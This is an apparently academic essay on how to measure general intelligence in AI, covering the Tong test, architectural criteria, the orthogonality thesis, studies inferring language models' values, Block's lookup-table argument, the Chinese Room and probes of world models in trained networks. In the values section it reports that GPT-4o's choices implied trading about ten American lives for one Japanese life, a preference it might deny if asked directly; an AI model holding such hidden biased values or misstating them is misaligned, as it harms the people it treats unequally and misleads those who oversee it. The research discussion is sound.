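The framework divides ability into vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. Each has five levels, based on the milestones of infant development, the judgement of AI experts and the history of AI. Values also have five levels, which rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. For example, cleaning a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. A system's level in each area is the level of the hardest task it can complete,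 and the result is six numbers, five for abilities and one for values.

To measure values, the examiner gives the system no instructions. In one example, a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. If the system moves the cup, the examiner counts this as a sign that it values safety.

If a system lacks an ability, such as vision, the platform supplies a ready-made model to fill the gap. This could distort the results, because the examiner would then be scoring the platform as well as the system.

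The test has produced at least one result. Song-Chun Zhu, who co-wrote both papers, introduced TongTong, a simulated little girl with her own value system, in the abstract of his 2025 ICLR talk, *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*. The Tong test put her intelligence at the level of a three- or four-year-old child. The abstract does not give the six numbers, and the researchers who designed the test also built TongTong. Results for systems built elsewhere, including language models that can do university mathematics, would be more informative.

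Goertzel called the test "fairly reasonable" in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* (2023), but said it tests "human-capable AGI" rather than AGI in general. He doubts that any single test could settle whether a system has either, because general intelligence is not a precisely defined quantity like temperature. Different systems will do well on different dimensions, so he would use such tests to explore what a system can do. His point about human-capable AGI applies especially to the values score, since a machine could be very intelligent without caring about what people care about.

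### Five pillars and four systems

Subasioglu and Subasioglu would look mainly at architecture. They define True Intelligence by five "pillars" that an examiner can assess, plus a sixth quality, how deeply the parts are interconnected, which they do not know how to measure. They rated four kinds of system from published descriptions, without running their own tests.

| Pillar | Evidence required | Language model that reasons | Robotics model | Soar | LIDA |
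|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embodied sensory fusion | Combines senses, at least one of them learnt by acting | No | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Core directives | Explores without outside reward and forms its own subgoals | No | No | No | Partial |
| Dynamic schemata | Can revise one piece of knowledge without full retraining | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-expert architecture | Specialised parts influence one another | Partial | Partial | Yes | Yes |
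| Orchestration layer | Notices and corrects its own errors unprompted | Partial | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Level (number of pillars)** | | **1 at most** | **1 to 2** | **3** | **3** |

Soar and LIDA are cognitive architectures, systems designed to model a whole mind. When Soar's knowledge doesn't determine its next step, it creates a subgoal of choosing one. In LIDA, pieces of information compete for attention, and those selected influence what the system does.

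The levels do not quite follow from the ratings. Under the paper's rules, a multi-expert architecture requires sensory fusion or dynamic schemata, and an orchestration layer requires dynamic schemata. The language model has neither fusion nor schemata, so its level should be 0. The treatment of "partial" ratings also varies. A partial rating might add a point for the robotics model but not for LIDA, which would otherwise reach the top level, 5.

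A more serious difficulty is that the older systems score higher but can do much less, as Subasioglu and Subasioglu readily admit. They think this shows that capability and architecture no longer go together, and that researchers who measure only capability have stopped noticing. But a scale that puts Soar above a current language model is probably not measuring general intelligence, though it may be a reasonable guide to human-like intelligence, which is what interests them.

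Subasioglu and Subasioglu also concede that most of their criteria are behavioural, but argue that some behaviour is possible only with a certain structure. For example, they argue that a system could not revise a single piece of knowledge without retraining unless it stored knowledge in a form that it could find and change. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one judges the behaviour. A language model with a file of notes can correct one note and then answer differently, and an examiner who saw only the answers might conclude that it had revised its knowledge. Subasioglu and Subasioglu would disagree, because correcting a note leaves the organisation of the model's knowledge unchanged. Ideally, they would disable or alter a component inside the system and see whether the expected behaviour changed.

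### Does general intelligence need values of its own?

People who say that general intelligence needs values may mean that it needs *some* values, or that it needs good ones.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis contradicts the claim that general intelligence requires good values. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Under this thesis, an extremely intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows minor exceptions. For example, a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent system with a strong desire to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

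He does not need to assume that morality is a matter of opinion. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine might plan very well but lack the faculty needed to understand them. *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis: if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals.

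If this is right, the Tong test's sixth number does not measure intelligence. A brilliant sand-counter would get a low score for values because it did not care about the baby. Peng and colleagues say that people need to trust a machine's values as well as its abilities, and this score would be very useful to know before letting the machine into a home. But it would be a measure of safety rather than intelligence. The core directives pillar avoids this problem because it concerns whether a system has lasting drives from which it forms other goals, and the sand-counter does.

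The sand-counter also gives us reason to doubt that an agent needs higher values to keep learning. Bostrom argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue many of the same intermediate goals. Learning is probably one of them, since counting the sand on a whole island might require surveying, statistics and persuading the residents. An agent with a simple value can therefore learn a great deal if it understands what would help it act on that value.

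The orthogonality thesis does not show that a system could be intelligent without goals. Bostrom mentions possible systems so alien that nothing in them clearly corresponds to human beliefs or desires, but even these would pursue some final goal. Chen and colleagues go further by describing an oracle with no goals. Morris and colleagues rate autonomy separately from performance.

He and colleagues reply that people should build values into AI. They say that models such as ChatGPT learnt from the conversations of people whose values conflict, so their answers may reflect mistaken or conflicting values. This is a good reason to choose a system's values carefully, but it has little to do with whether the system is intelligent. The phrase "values of its own" is also odd, because He and colleagues want developers to define the values in advance.

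An instruction might also supply the broad goal. If someone tells a robot, "Look after this house and the people in it," and the robot notices a cup at the edge of the table and moves it, it has worked out a task that nobody gave it. That takes skill at finding means to an end, which is intelligence in Bostrom's sense, and it makes little difference whether the goal came from training or from the owner. A system that needed separate instructions for every cup would be much less general. So general intelligence seems to require the ability to turn a broad goal into tasks, but not that the goal originate in the system.

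Subasioglu and Subasioglu think that a system's directives shape how it organises its knowledge, so two systems with identical experience but different directives would store what they learnt differently. They present this as a testable prediction. If it proved true, a system's values would affect which new problems it found easy, and examiners could not treat values and abilities as separate scores.

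### Inferring values from choices

Some researchers think that language models already have values. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. From the choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number showing how much the model favours it. Because a model does not always choose the same way, each utility has an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model prefers x to y is

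P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))],

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted the choices of larger models better. These models also contradicted themselves less. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models.

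Two studies from June 2026 make this conclusion less secure. For *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 fixed alternatives. A model passed a comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. To take an invented example, a model that would rather cure a painful disease than protect a forest should still choose the cure if the disease is also fatal.

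The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini was more coherent on this test than GPT-5.4, passing 74% of the comparisons to GPT-5.4's 59% with reasoning on, and 54% to 41% with reasoning off. The standard is strict, since one small dip among seven versions counts as a failure, but the results show that a neat ranking of a fixed list may not extend to slightly different cases.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* whether models would work harder for what they prefer. They first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings predicted about 94% of further choices. Then they gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and translations, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work was judged the best. Other AI models compared the finished work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

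Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, since work done after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons with work done without one. On this evidence, a model can rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by that ranking to write well. But the models may instead have worked equally well for different outcomes because developers train them to be helpful whatever the topic, much as a conscientious translator works equally carefully whichever charity will get the fee. The outcome did sometimes affect the models' work, which was somewhat worse when success would fund something harmful.

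It may not even be clear whose values a model's choices reveal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found an internal signal that predicted which tasks a model would choose. When they told the model to play an evil character, the signal's relative rating of harmful and harmless tasks reversed.

### Could not, or did not care?

All these studies infer values from what models choose or do, just as performance tests infer abilities. The inference has the same weakness, because behaviour depends on both what an agent wants and what it understands, and a single action rarely shows which was responsible. A robot might move the cup because it values safety, or because its developers trained it on thousands of rooms with cups near the edges of tables. If it leaves the cup alone, it may be indifferent to safety, or it may not realise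 that the cup could fall.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate the two, at least for goals that the examiner supplies. They measured how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks any number of times, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so it needed several. Everitt and colleagues separately tested how well the model could estimate a block's height and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. Suppose choosing blocks at random gives a tower of 15 cm, the model's measuring ability should give 19 cm, and it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is then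 (17 − 15) / (19 − 15), or 0.5.

Most of the models, which date from early 2025 or before, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger job. Telling one model to "really go for it" narrowed the gap but did not close it. Everitt and colleagues considered whether the models had failed to understand how the parts of the job fitted together, but the models' written reasoning nearly always described the right approach. Perhaps the models were pursuing another goal as well, since developers may train them to keep their answers short.

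A similar method could improve the Tong test. Before leaving a robot alone with the cup, the examiner could check that it can recognise the danger and move a cup safely. If it can do both but leaves the cup where it is, lack of ability is an unlikely explanation, and the examiner has better evidence that it does not care about safety or cares more about something else. The examiner could also test it with other hazards, such as a loose stair carpet or a pan left on the stove, to distinguish a concern for safety from a habit of moving cups.

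## Whether identical behaviour can hide a difference in intelligence

An examiner can often separate two explanations of a system's behaviour by setting more tests, but only if the explanations predict different behaviour in some situation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that had no intelligence of its own but would reply sensibly to anything anyone typed for an hour. An examiner could not detect its lack of intelligence through any conversation within that hour.

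### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) uses "intelligence" to mean possessing thought or reason, not being cleverer than someone else. He first improves and then attacks behaviourism about intelligence, the view that being intelligent is nothing more than behaving, or being able to behave, in certain ways.

On the crudest version, a system is intelligent if it passes a Turing test. But a system might pass by luck or because the judges are gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words such as "father" and replying with stock questions. It was convincing enough that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Block therefore drops the judge and grants, for the sake of argument, that someone could define a "sensible" reply.

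In a better version, an intelligent system is *disposed* to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. But a paralysed person isn't disposed to reply at all, and an intelligent machine might give foolish replies because it thinks that is in its interest. Block therefore moves to the *capacity* to reply sensibly, which a system can have without being able or willing to use it. This version avoids the standard objections to behaviourism. For example, someone can pretend to be in pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

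The machine is Block's answer to that. A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers listing every conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The programmers could do the same for a test of any fixed length.

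The argument is then:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The lookup machine is logically possible and has that capacity.
3. The lookup machine is not intelligent.
4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the last claim psychologism. His argument depends mostly on the third premise, which he supports with the example of Jones, a chess player who plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both by copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Once you know this, you can't judge from the games how clever Jones is. Similarly, if the machine makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

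Block says that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own, not just its makers'. It would not have to think as people do. If we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, it would be chauvinistic to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. Block claims only that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking everything up, doesn't count as intelligent.

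### How big would the table be?

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) calculates that a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000^100, or 10^400, possible strings of 100 words. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10^100 sensible conversations of that length. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so a machine that stored one conversation on each atom would need 10^20 universes to hold them all.

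The machine can save space by storing one reply to each thing the judge might say, instead of every sensible conversation. The number of replies then depends only on the judge's words. If the judge supplies half of the 100 words, the machine needs about 10^50 replies, which is fewer than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. But the number of replies reaches 10^80 once the judge has said 80 words, which takes less than a minute at an ordinary speaking rate, and every further word multiplies it by ten.

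Block considered a similar calculation, which gives 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, but did not think it weakened his argument. Behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence *is*, and a single logically possible exception refutes such an account. If a definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one.

He also suggested that a smaller machine, with a modest table and a few tricks, might do as well as most people, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects that nobody has shown how to shrink the table this much without solving the hard problems of AI. He estimates that the number of entries for an hour of typing would have more than 17,000 digits, and that a few tricks would barely reduce it.

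### Can a test rule out the table?

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber accepts that Block's machine is conceivable, but argues in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007) that an ordinary conversation can show that a system is not such a machine.

One might try to exclude the machine by definition, by requiring an intelligent system to reply sensibly without a memory that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block anticipated this and replied that it concedes his point, because the requirement concerns what goes on inside the system. Shieber answers that a test can reveal whether a system meets the requirement.

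He borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose a friend claims to taste the difference between two colas. You secretly toss a coin to decide which to pour, then ask your friend which it is. A friend who can't taste the difference has to guess, and has only about one chance in a million of being right twenty times in a row. By repeating the test, you can make the remaining doubt as small as you like, although you can't prove the claim as you would a theorem.

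Shieber applies this first to the capacity to converse. A system counts as having the capacity if it would reply sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. If a judge picks k of these conversations at random, the probability that a system without the capacity would reply sensibly in at least three-quarters of them is less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about one in 500 for 100 conversations and one in 10^27 for 1,000.

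He next considers how much a table could hold, using a deliberately generous estimate that the universe can store at most 10^200 bits. Because much of English text is predictable, it carries only about one bit of information per character. There are therefore about 10^200 different passages of 670 characters, or 140 words, which people can speak in under a minute. No table in this universe could cover all conversations much longer than that. Even if the storage estimate were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the limit would rise to only about 800 words. In a longer test, a table would lack answers to most questions, so a judge who chose questions at random would soon find a gap.

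By Bayes' rule, the complete table barely affects the probability that a successful system is intelligent, because such a table can't exist. Other explanations for the system's success still affect that probability. Shieber himself describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as Jones plays chess. The program needs almost no memory, so testers have to exclude it by controlling what the system is connected to.

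Choosing the questions at random also matters. Shieber warns that a staged demonstration can look impressive while showing nothing, because the questioner knows what the program handles well.

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2011) points out that because human conversations are finite, a lookup table could in principle reproduce any of them. A computer passing a Turing test is therefore not impossible in principle, and a sceptic such as the physicist Roger Penrose would have to claim that any program that passed would need resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test. Doubling the length of a conversation roughly squares the number of entries in a table, whereas an efficient program might need only two or four times as much memory or time. Nobody has shown that passing the test requires exponential growth,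 and Aaronson sees little hope of a proof, since mathematicians can't yet prove much simpler claims of this kind.

### What survives

McDermott casts doubt on the third premise of Block's argument. He imagines a program that accurately models a person's mind. Programmers routinely make software faster by replacing a loop with its steps written out in full, which leaves its behaviour unchanged. If they kept making changes like this to the model, and had unlimited space, they would eventually have a lookup table. It is hard to identify a step at which the program would have stopped being intelligent.

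The same reasoning would imply that nobody ever goes bald, since losing a single hair never makes the difference. Also, to fill the table, a computer would have to work out the model's reply to every possible remark, so perhaps the thinking happened then and the table only records it. But McDermott does show that the premise rests on an intuition about a machine too large to imagine properly.

*Behaviorism and psychologism* defends behaviourism in another way, arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its processing. This would meet Block's challenge if the machine behaved differently from an intelligent person in some relevant way, but Block designed it to reply sensibly whatever the judge says.

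I accept Block's conclusion about definitions but reject the sceptical conclusion that people often draw from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes treating the test as evidence of thought from treating it as logically sufficient for thought. Block's machine is an objection only to treating it as sufficient. It is therefore a problem for anyone who says that general intelligence simply *is* success at tasks, including Legg and Hutter, who were content to count a lookup table as intelligent if it worked. It poses little problem for an inference to the best explanation, which does not have to rule out every conceivable alternative.

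Shieber claims only to have defeated Block's argument, not to have shown that passing a Turing test is enough for intelligence. A small program might still produce the right behaviour in some unintelligent way. Block suggested a computer that predicts your replies by calculating what your neurons will do, which he thought was arguably not intelligent. According to Shieber, Block later said that this went too far.

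### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle published a better-known thought experiment at about the same time, in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules, which mention only the shapes of the characters, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding, since the man does everything a computer would do and still doesn't understand any Chinese.

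Searle's claim is much broader than Block's. Block objects to one extremely simple kind of program, and thinks that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent. Searle claims that no program, however sophisticated, understands anything merely by running.

But understanding is not the same as intelligence. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) notes that Searle's argument is about genuine understanding, or intentionality, which is a thought's being about something. If general intelligence is whatever lets a system cope with a wide range of tasks, the room might have it without understanding Chinese. Searle could accept that a machine will handle any new problem and still deny that it understands the problem. The Chinese Room therefore counts against inferring general intelligence from performance only if general intelligence includes understanding in Searle's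 sense.

The most common answer to Searle is the systems reply. It says that the man is only one part of the room, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of man, rules and notes, just as nobody expects a single brain cell to understand English. Searle answers that if the man memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Supporters of the systems reply can respond that his head would then contain a second system that understands Chinese, even though he can't tell. Neither side has an independent way to check whether it does, which is a good reason not to make a test of general intelligence depend on the answer.

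Searle's image of a man with a rulebook may also mislead us. *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety* (2026) points out that the book could be a vast list of separate replies or a compact procedure that reuses the same rules. According to Aaronson, some of Searle's critics think his argument is persuasive only because we imagine something like the list. They say that to explain how a compact program could converse so well, we would have to suppose that it represents abstract ideas and can learn and reason. Aaronson finds this interesting but won't endorse it, because whether something has a mind would then depend on the difference between polynomial and exponential growth.

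### From a table to a trained network

A language model is too small to be a complete lookup table, so it has to compress what it learns. If a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, then by Shieber's method of calculation a table of the same size could not hold a reply to every plausible remark of more than about nine words.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* makes compression part of the definition. A table that stores C bits and gives N answers scores log₂ N ÷ C. A table of 1,024 ten-bit answers therefore scores 10 ÷ 10,240, or about 0.001. If a 200-bit program could produce the same answers, the same ratio would give it 0.05, about fifty times as much. This identifies Block's machine, but it also gives smaller systems higher scores just for being smaller. Legg and Hutter's rat, which could solve problems as well as a person but had a smaller brain, would be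 rated more intelligent than the person.

There is also direct evidence that trained networks do more than look things up. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, describes Othello-GPT, a network that researchers trained on records of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules. The researchers then retrained it on records that left out a quarter of the game's possible lines of play. In ordinary games, including ones that followed the missing lines, 99.98% of its moves were legal.

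In another experiment, researchers showed a language model 60 colour codes with their names and asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three guesses 34% of the time, compared with 13% when the researchers shuffled the pairs at random. When they gave each code a new name but kept the relationships between colours the same, the figure was 36%, although the model could hardly have memorised these pairs. Yetman concludes that models like these represent the structure of a subject instead of just storing examples.

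But a system can go beyond its examples without having learnt anything very general. Yetman imagines a translator that compares words by their pairs of letters. It has learnt that "kitten" is *chaton* in French. When given "kitty", it matches the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* and correctly answers *chaton*. Yetman's point is that even this translator represents features of words. It does, but "kitchen" also shares three pairs with "kitten", so a translator that had never seen "kitchen" might wrongly answer *chaton* for that too.

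A network may contain an enormous number of shortcuts like this one, each of which handles some of the questions people ask. Shieber's argument can't rule this out, because shortcuts take up far less space than a lookup table. Some findings fit this picture. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that pass tests of recognising another person's false belief, but warns that this success is often brittle and that small changes can cause the models to make mistakes. By contrast, *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) cites an experiment in which a network learning modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, first memorised answers, then learnt a general method and discarded what it had memorised. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reviews evidence of both kinds and concludes, with some qualifications, that language models are more than approximate lookup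 tables.

The clock-face network also shows how this problem differs from Block's. It could answer the sums it had practised both before and after the change, so a test would have needed new sums to reveal the difference. Block's two systems both reply sensibly to everything, whereas two real networks may only have given the same answers so far. Testers who suspect a shortcut can look for a task on which it and a general method would give different answers. To find one, they have to guess which shortcuts the network might have learnt, or look inside it to find out.

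## What the internals of trained models add to their scores

A network that makes legal moves in the board game Othello might keep track of the discs on the board, or it might only have learnt which moves tend to follow which. Its score for legal moves fits both explanations. Researchers have tried to determine which is right by looking inside the network for a representation of the board.

### A board inside a network

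Othello-GPT's training data contained moves but no boards. When the network predicts a move, each of its artificial neurons takes on a numerical value, called an activation. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes 64 probes, small programs that were each trained to classify one square of the board as black, white or empty from these activations. The probes were highly accurate.

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the activations to match a different board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. A network that had learnt only which moves follow which would have no internal board to change. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* notes that the change in predictions confirms that the internal board helps to cause the moves.

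These early probes were small neural networks, so they might have computed the board state themselves. Simpler probes, which only multiply the activations by fixed weights and add up the results, had done badly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the simpler probes work if they classify discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of black or white. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports further evidence of internal board representations in a range of models, including Qwen2.5. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network first updates its representation of the board, then uses it to predict legal moves.

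*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis which found that the model updates the board using a large collection of narrow rules. One of these applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. Othello has a single rule for flipping discs, which covers every square and direction. The difference matters only if the narrow rules fail to cover some cases.

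### Good directions, bad map

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, looked for such gaps in networks that give directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and turned routes between them into lists of compass directions. They then trained three networks on these lists, without giving them a map. The first was trained on the shortest routes, the second on routes that became the shortest when the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic, and the third on random wanderings.

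On new trips, the networks gave a legal route to the destination at least 96% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly every turn was legal too, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs tall. A program that picked columns at random would choose a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

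The researchers then added detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that left a route to the destination. The table gives the percentage of trips that still succeeded.

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest routes with altered streets | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
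| Random routes | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest routes used in training averaged a little under 40 directions. With a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about a third of trips that long would include one, and about a third of the trips failed. This suggests that a single detour usually made the network trained on shortest routes fail.

Another test suggests why. A driver heading for a given destination has the same options at a corner whichever route led there. The shortest-route network treated two such routes alike only about 10% of the time. The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's directions, interpreting them as favorably as they could. The maps had streets that ran in impossible directions or passed over other streets. Random errors don't explain this, because adding errors at the same rate to correct directions produced a map much closer to the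 real one.

That last comparison used the network trained on random routes, which was also the one that coped well with detours, so a network with an incoherent map can still give good directions.

All these tests used only the networks' outputs. The one test of a network's internals gave a better result. A probe of the shortest-route network's activations correctly identified the intersection the taxi had reached 91% of the time. The activations contained the taxi's location, but the network could not use it to find a new route after a detour. An examiner who relied on the probe might have wrongly concluded that the network had a good map of Manhattan.

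The same methods separated two Othello networks that had looked equally good on earlier tests. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves on it, while one trained on artificial games still played almost perfectly. The collection of narrow rules came from a network trained on artificial games, so such a collection can be complete enough for a network to play well. Artificial games and random routes probably also cover more of the unusual situations that experts and good drivers avoid.

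Vafa and colleagues tested language models as well, with puzzles about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to fix the answer. But when two sets of clues allowed the same seating arrangements, its judgments about which further clues were possible matched only 21% of the time. In other tests reviewed in *Agentic Large Language Models*, GPT-4 made up routes and got stuck in loops when it had to find shortcuts and detours. GPT-4 is far behind the models of late 2026, so these results are better evidence that a model with a perfect score can have such a flaw than that current models have it.

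The flaw has been hard to fix in the taxi networks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks to predict up to eight turns ahead and to match those predictions to the activations the networks would have after actually making the turns. This raised the average similarity between the activations for two routes to the same place from 0.69 to 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. Yet with detours at 1% of turns, the success rate rose only from 69% to 73%, which suggests that a network's internals can look much better with little gain in performance.

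### Kepler or Newton?

Johannes Kepler could predict planets' positions because he had found that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity explained the ellipses and also solved problems that had nothing to do with predicting orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has learnt anything like Newton's law.

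Researchers trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. A network that already relied on this law should need few examples. But after training on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest badly.

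The researchers next trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its predictions in each of five samples. They got five different formulas, all wrong, and three left out distance. When they did the same with a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

A network could perfectly predict the orbit of a light planet without representing the planet's mass, because the orbit reveals almost nothing about it. The force does depend on that mass, so the test may seem unfair. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two of the true forces from each test system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass and again got a wrong formula.

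They tried a smaller version on three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions in five simulated systems, with ten force values for each system, and had to fill in the missing values. Most of the results were poor. These models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but the instructions did not say that the numbers were forces. The models may have failed to recognise a problem they could solve, which would still be a weakness in a system meant to cope with new tasks.

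The results for Othello were more mixed. When the researchers retrained networks to output the whole board, the board was often wrong but allowed exactly the same moves as the right one. The networks had apparently tracked only as much of the board as they needed to move legally. What they had learnt still helped with other tasks. A network already trained to predict moves reached 96% accuracy when retrained to identify whether black or white had more discs, compared with 75% for a network of the same design that started from scratch.

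Like the detours, these tests measure behaviour, although they do so after further training. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) looked inside the orbit network and found a more basic problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were close together in space. It did so only roughly, with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four fuzzy clouds in its internal map. Without accurate distances, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on them.

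Liu and colleagues therefore trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with small errors added so that the networks would learn to recover from their own mistakes. What a network learnt depended on how many past positions it could use. When it had the last 100, its activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, they encoded the force better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they give the planet's location and velocity, and the force then determines where it goes next.

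The Kepler-like network made the better predictions, so anyone who judged by the score alone would choose it. A physicist might prefer the network based on forces, which Liu and colleagues speculate would cope better with situations unlike its training data. One could test this with a spacecraft that is orbiting the sun and changes course by briefly firing its engine. The Kepler-like network, which fits an ellipse to the last 100 positions, would probably make errors for some time afterwards, but the force-based network, which uses only the last two, should recover almost at once.

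### The same picture from two networks

New tasks exposed the flaws in the taxi and orbit networks, but Kumar and colleagues describe two networks that give practically the same output for every possible input. This makes them the nearest real counterpart to Block's comparison between a lookup table and an intelligent speaker.

Two networks each draw a picture of a skull. Given the position of a point in the picture, each network outputs the colour of that point, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and bred new ones from them. The researchers trained the other to copy the skull using gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights little by little to reduce its errors.

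Because each neuron's activations also form a picture, the researchers could see how the networks built up the skull. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and different neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two sides match only at the final output, after twelve layers of irregular patterns. Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network only distorted the picture.

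*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* describes a trained network whose organisation is "fractured", because it stores what should be one idea in separate pieces, and "entangled", because changing one feature disturbs others. Its hypothesis is that standard training tends to produce such networks, including large language models, and that this worsens generalisation, creativity and learning.

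The skull example shows that such a difference can exist, but not how common it is. Picbreeder's visitors may have favoured regular, symmetrical pictures, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did. It would be surprising if a network trained only to match the picture's colours had developed the same internal organisation.

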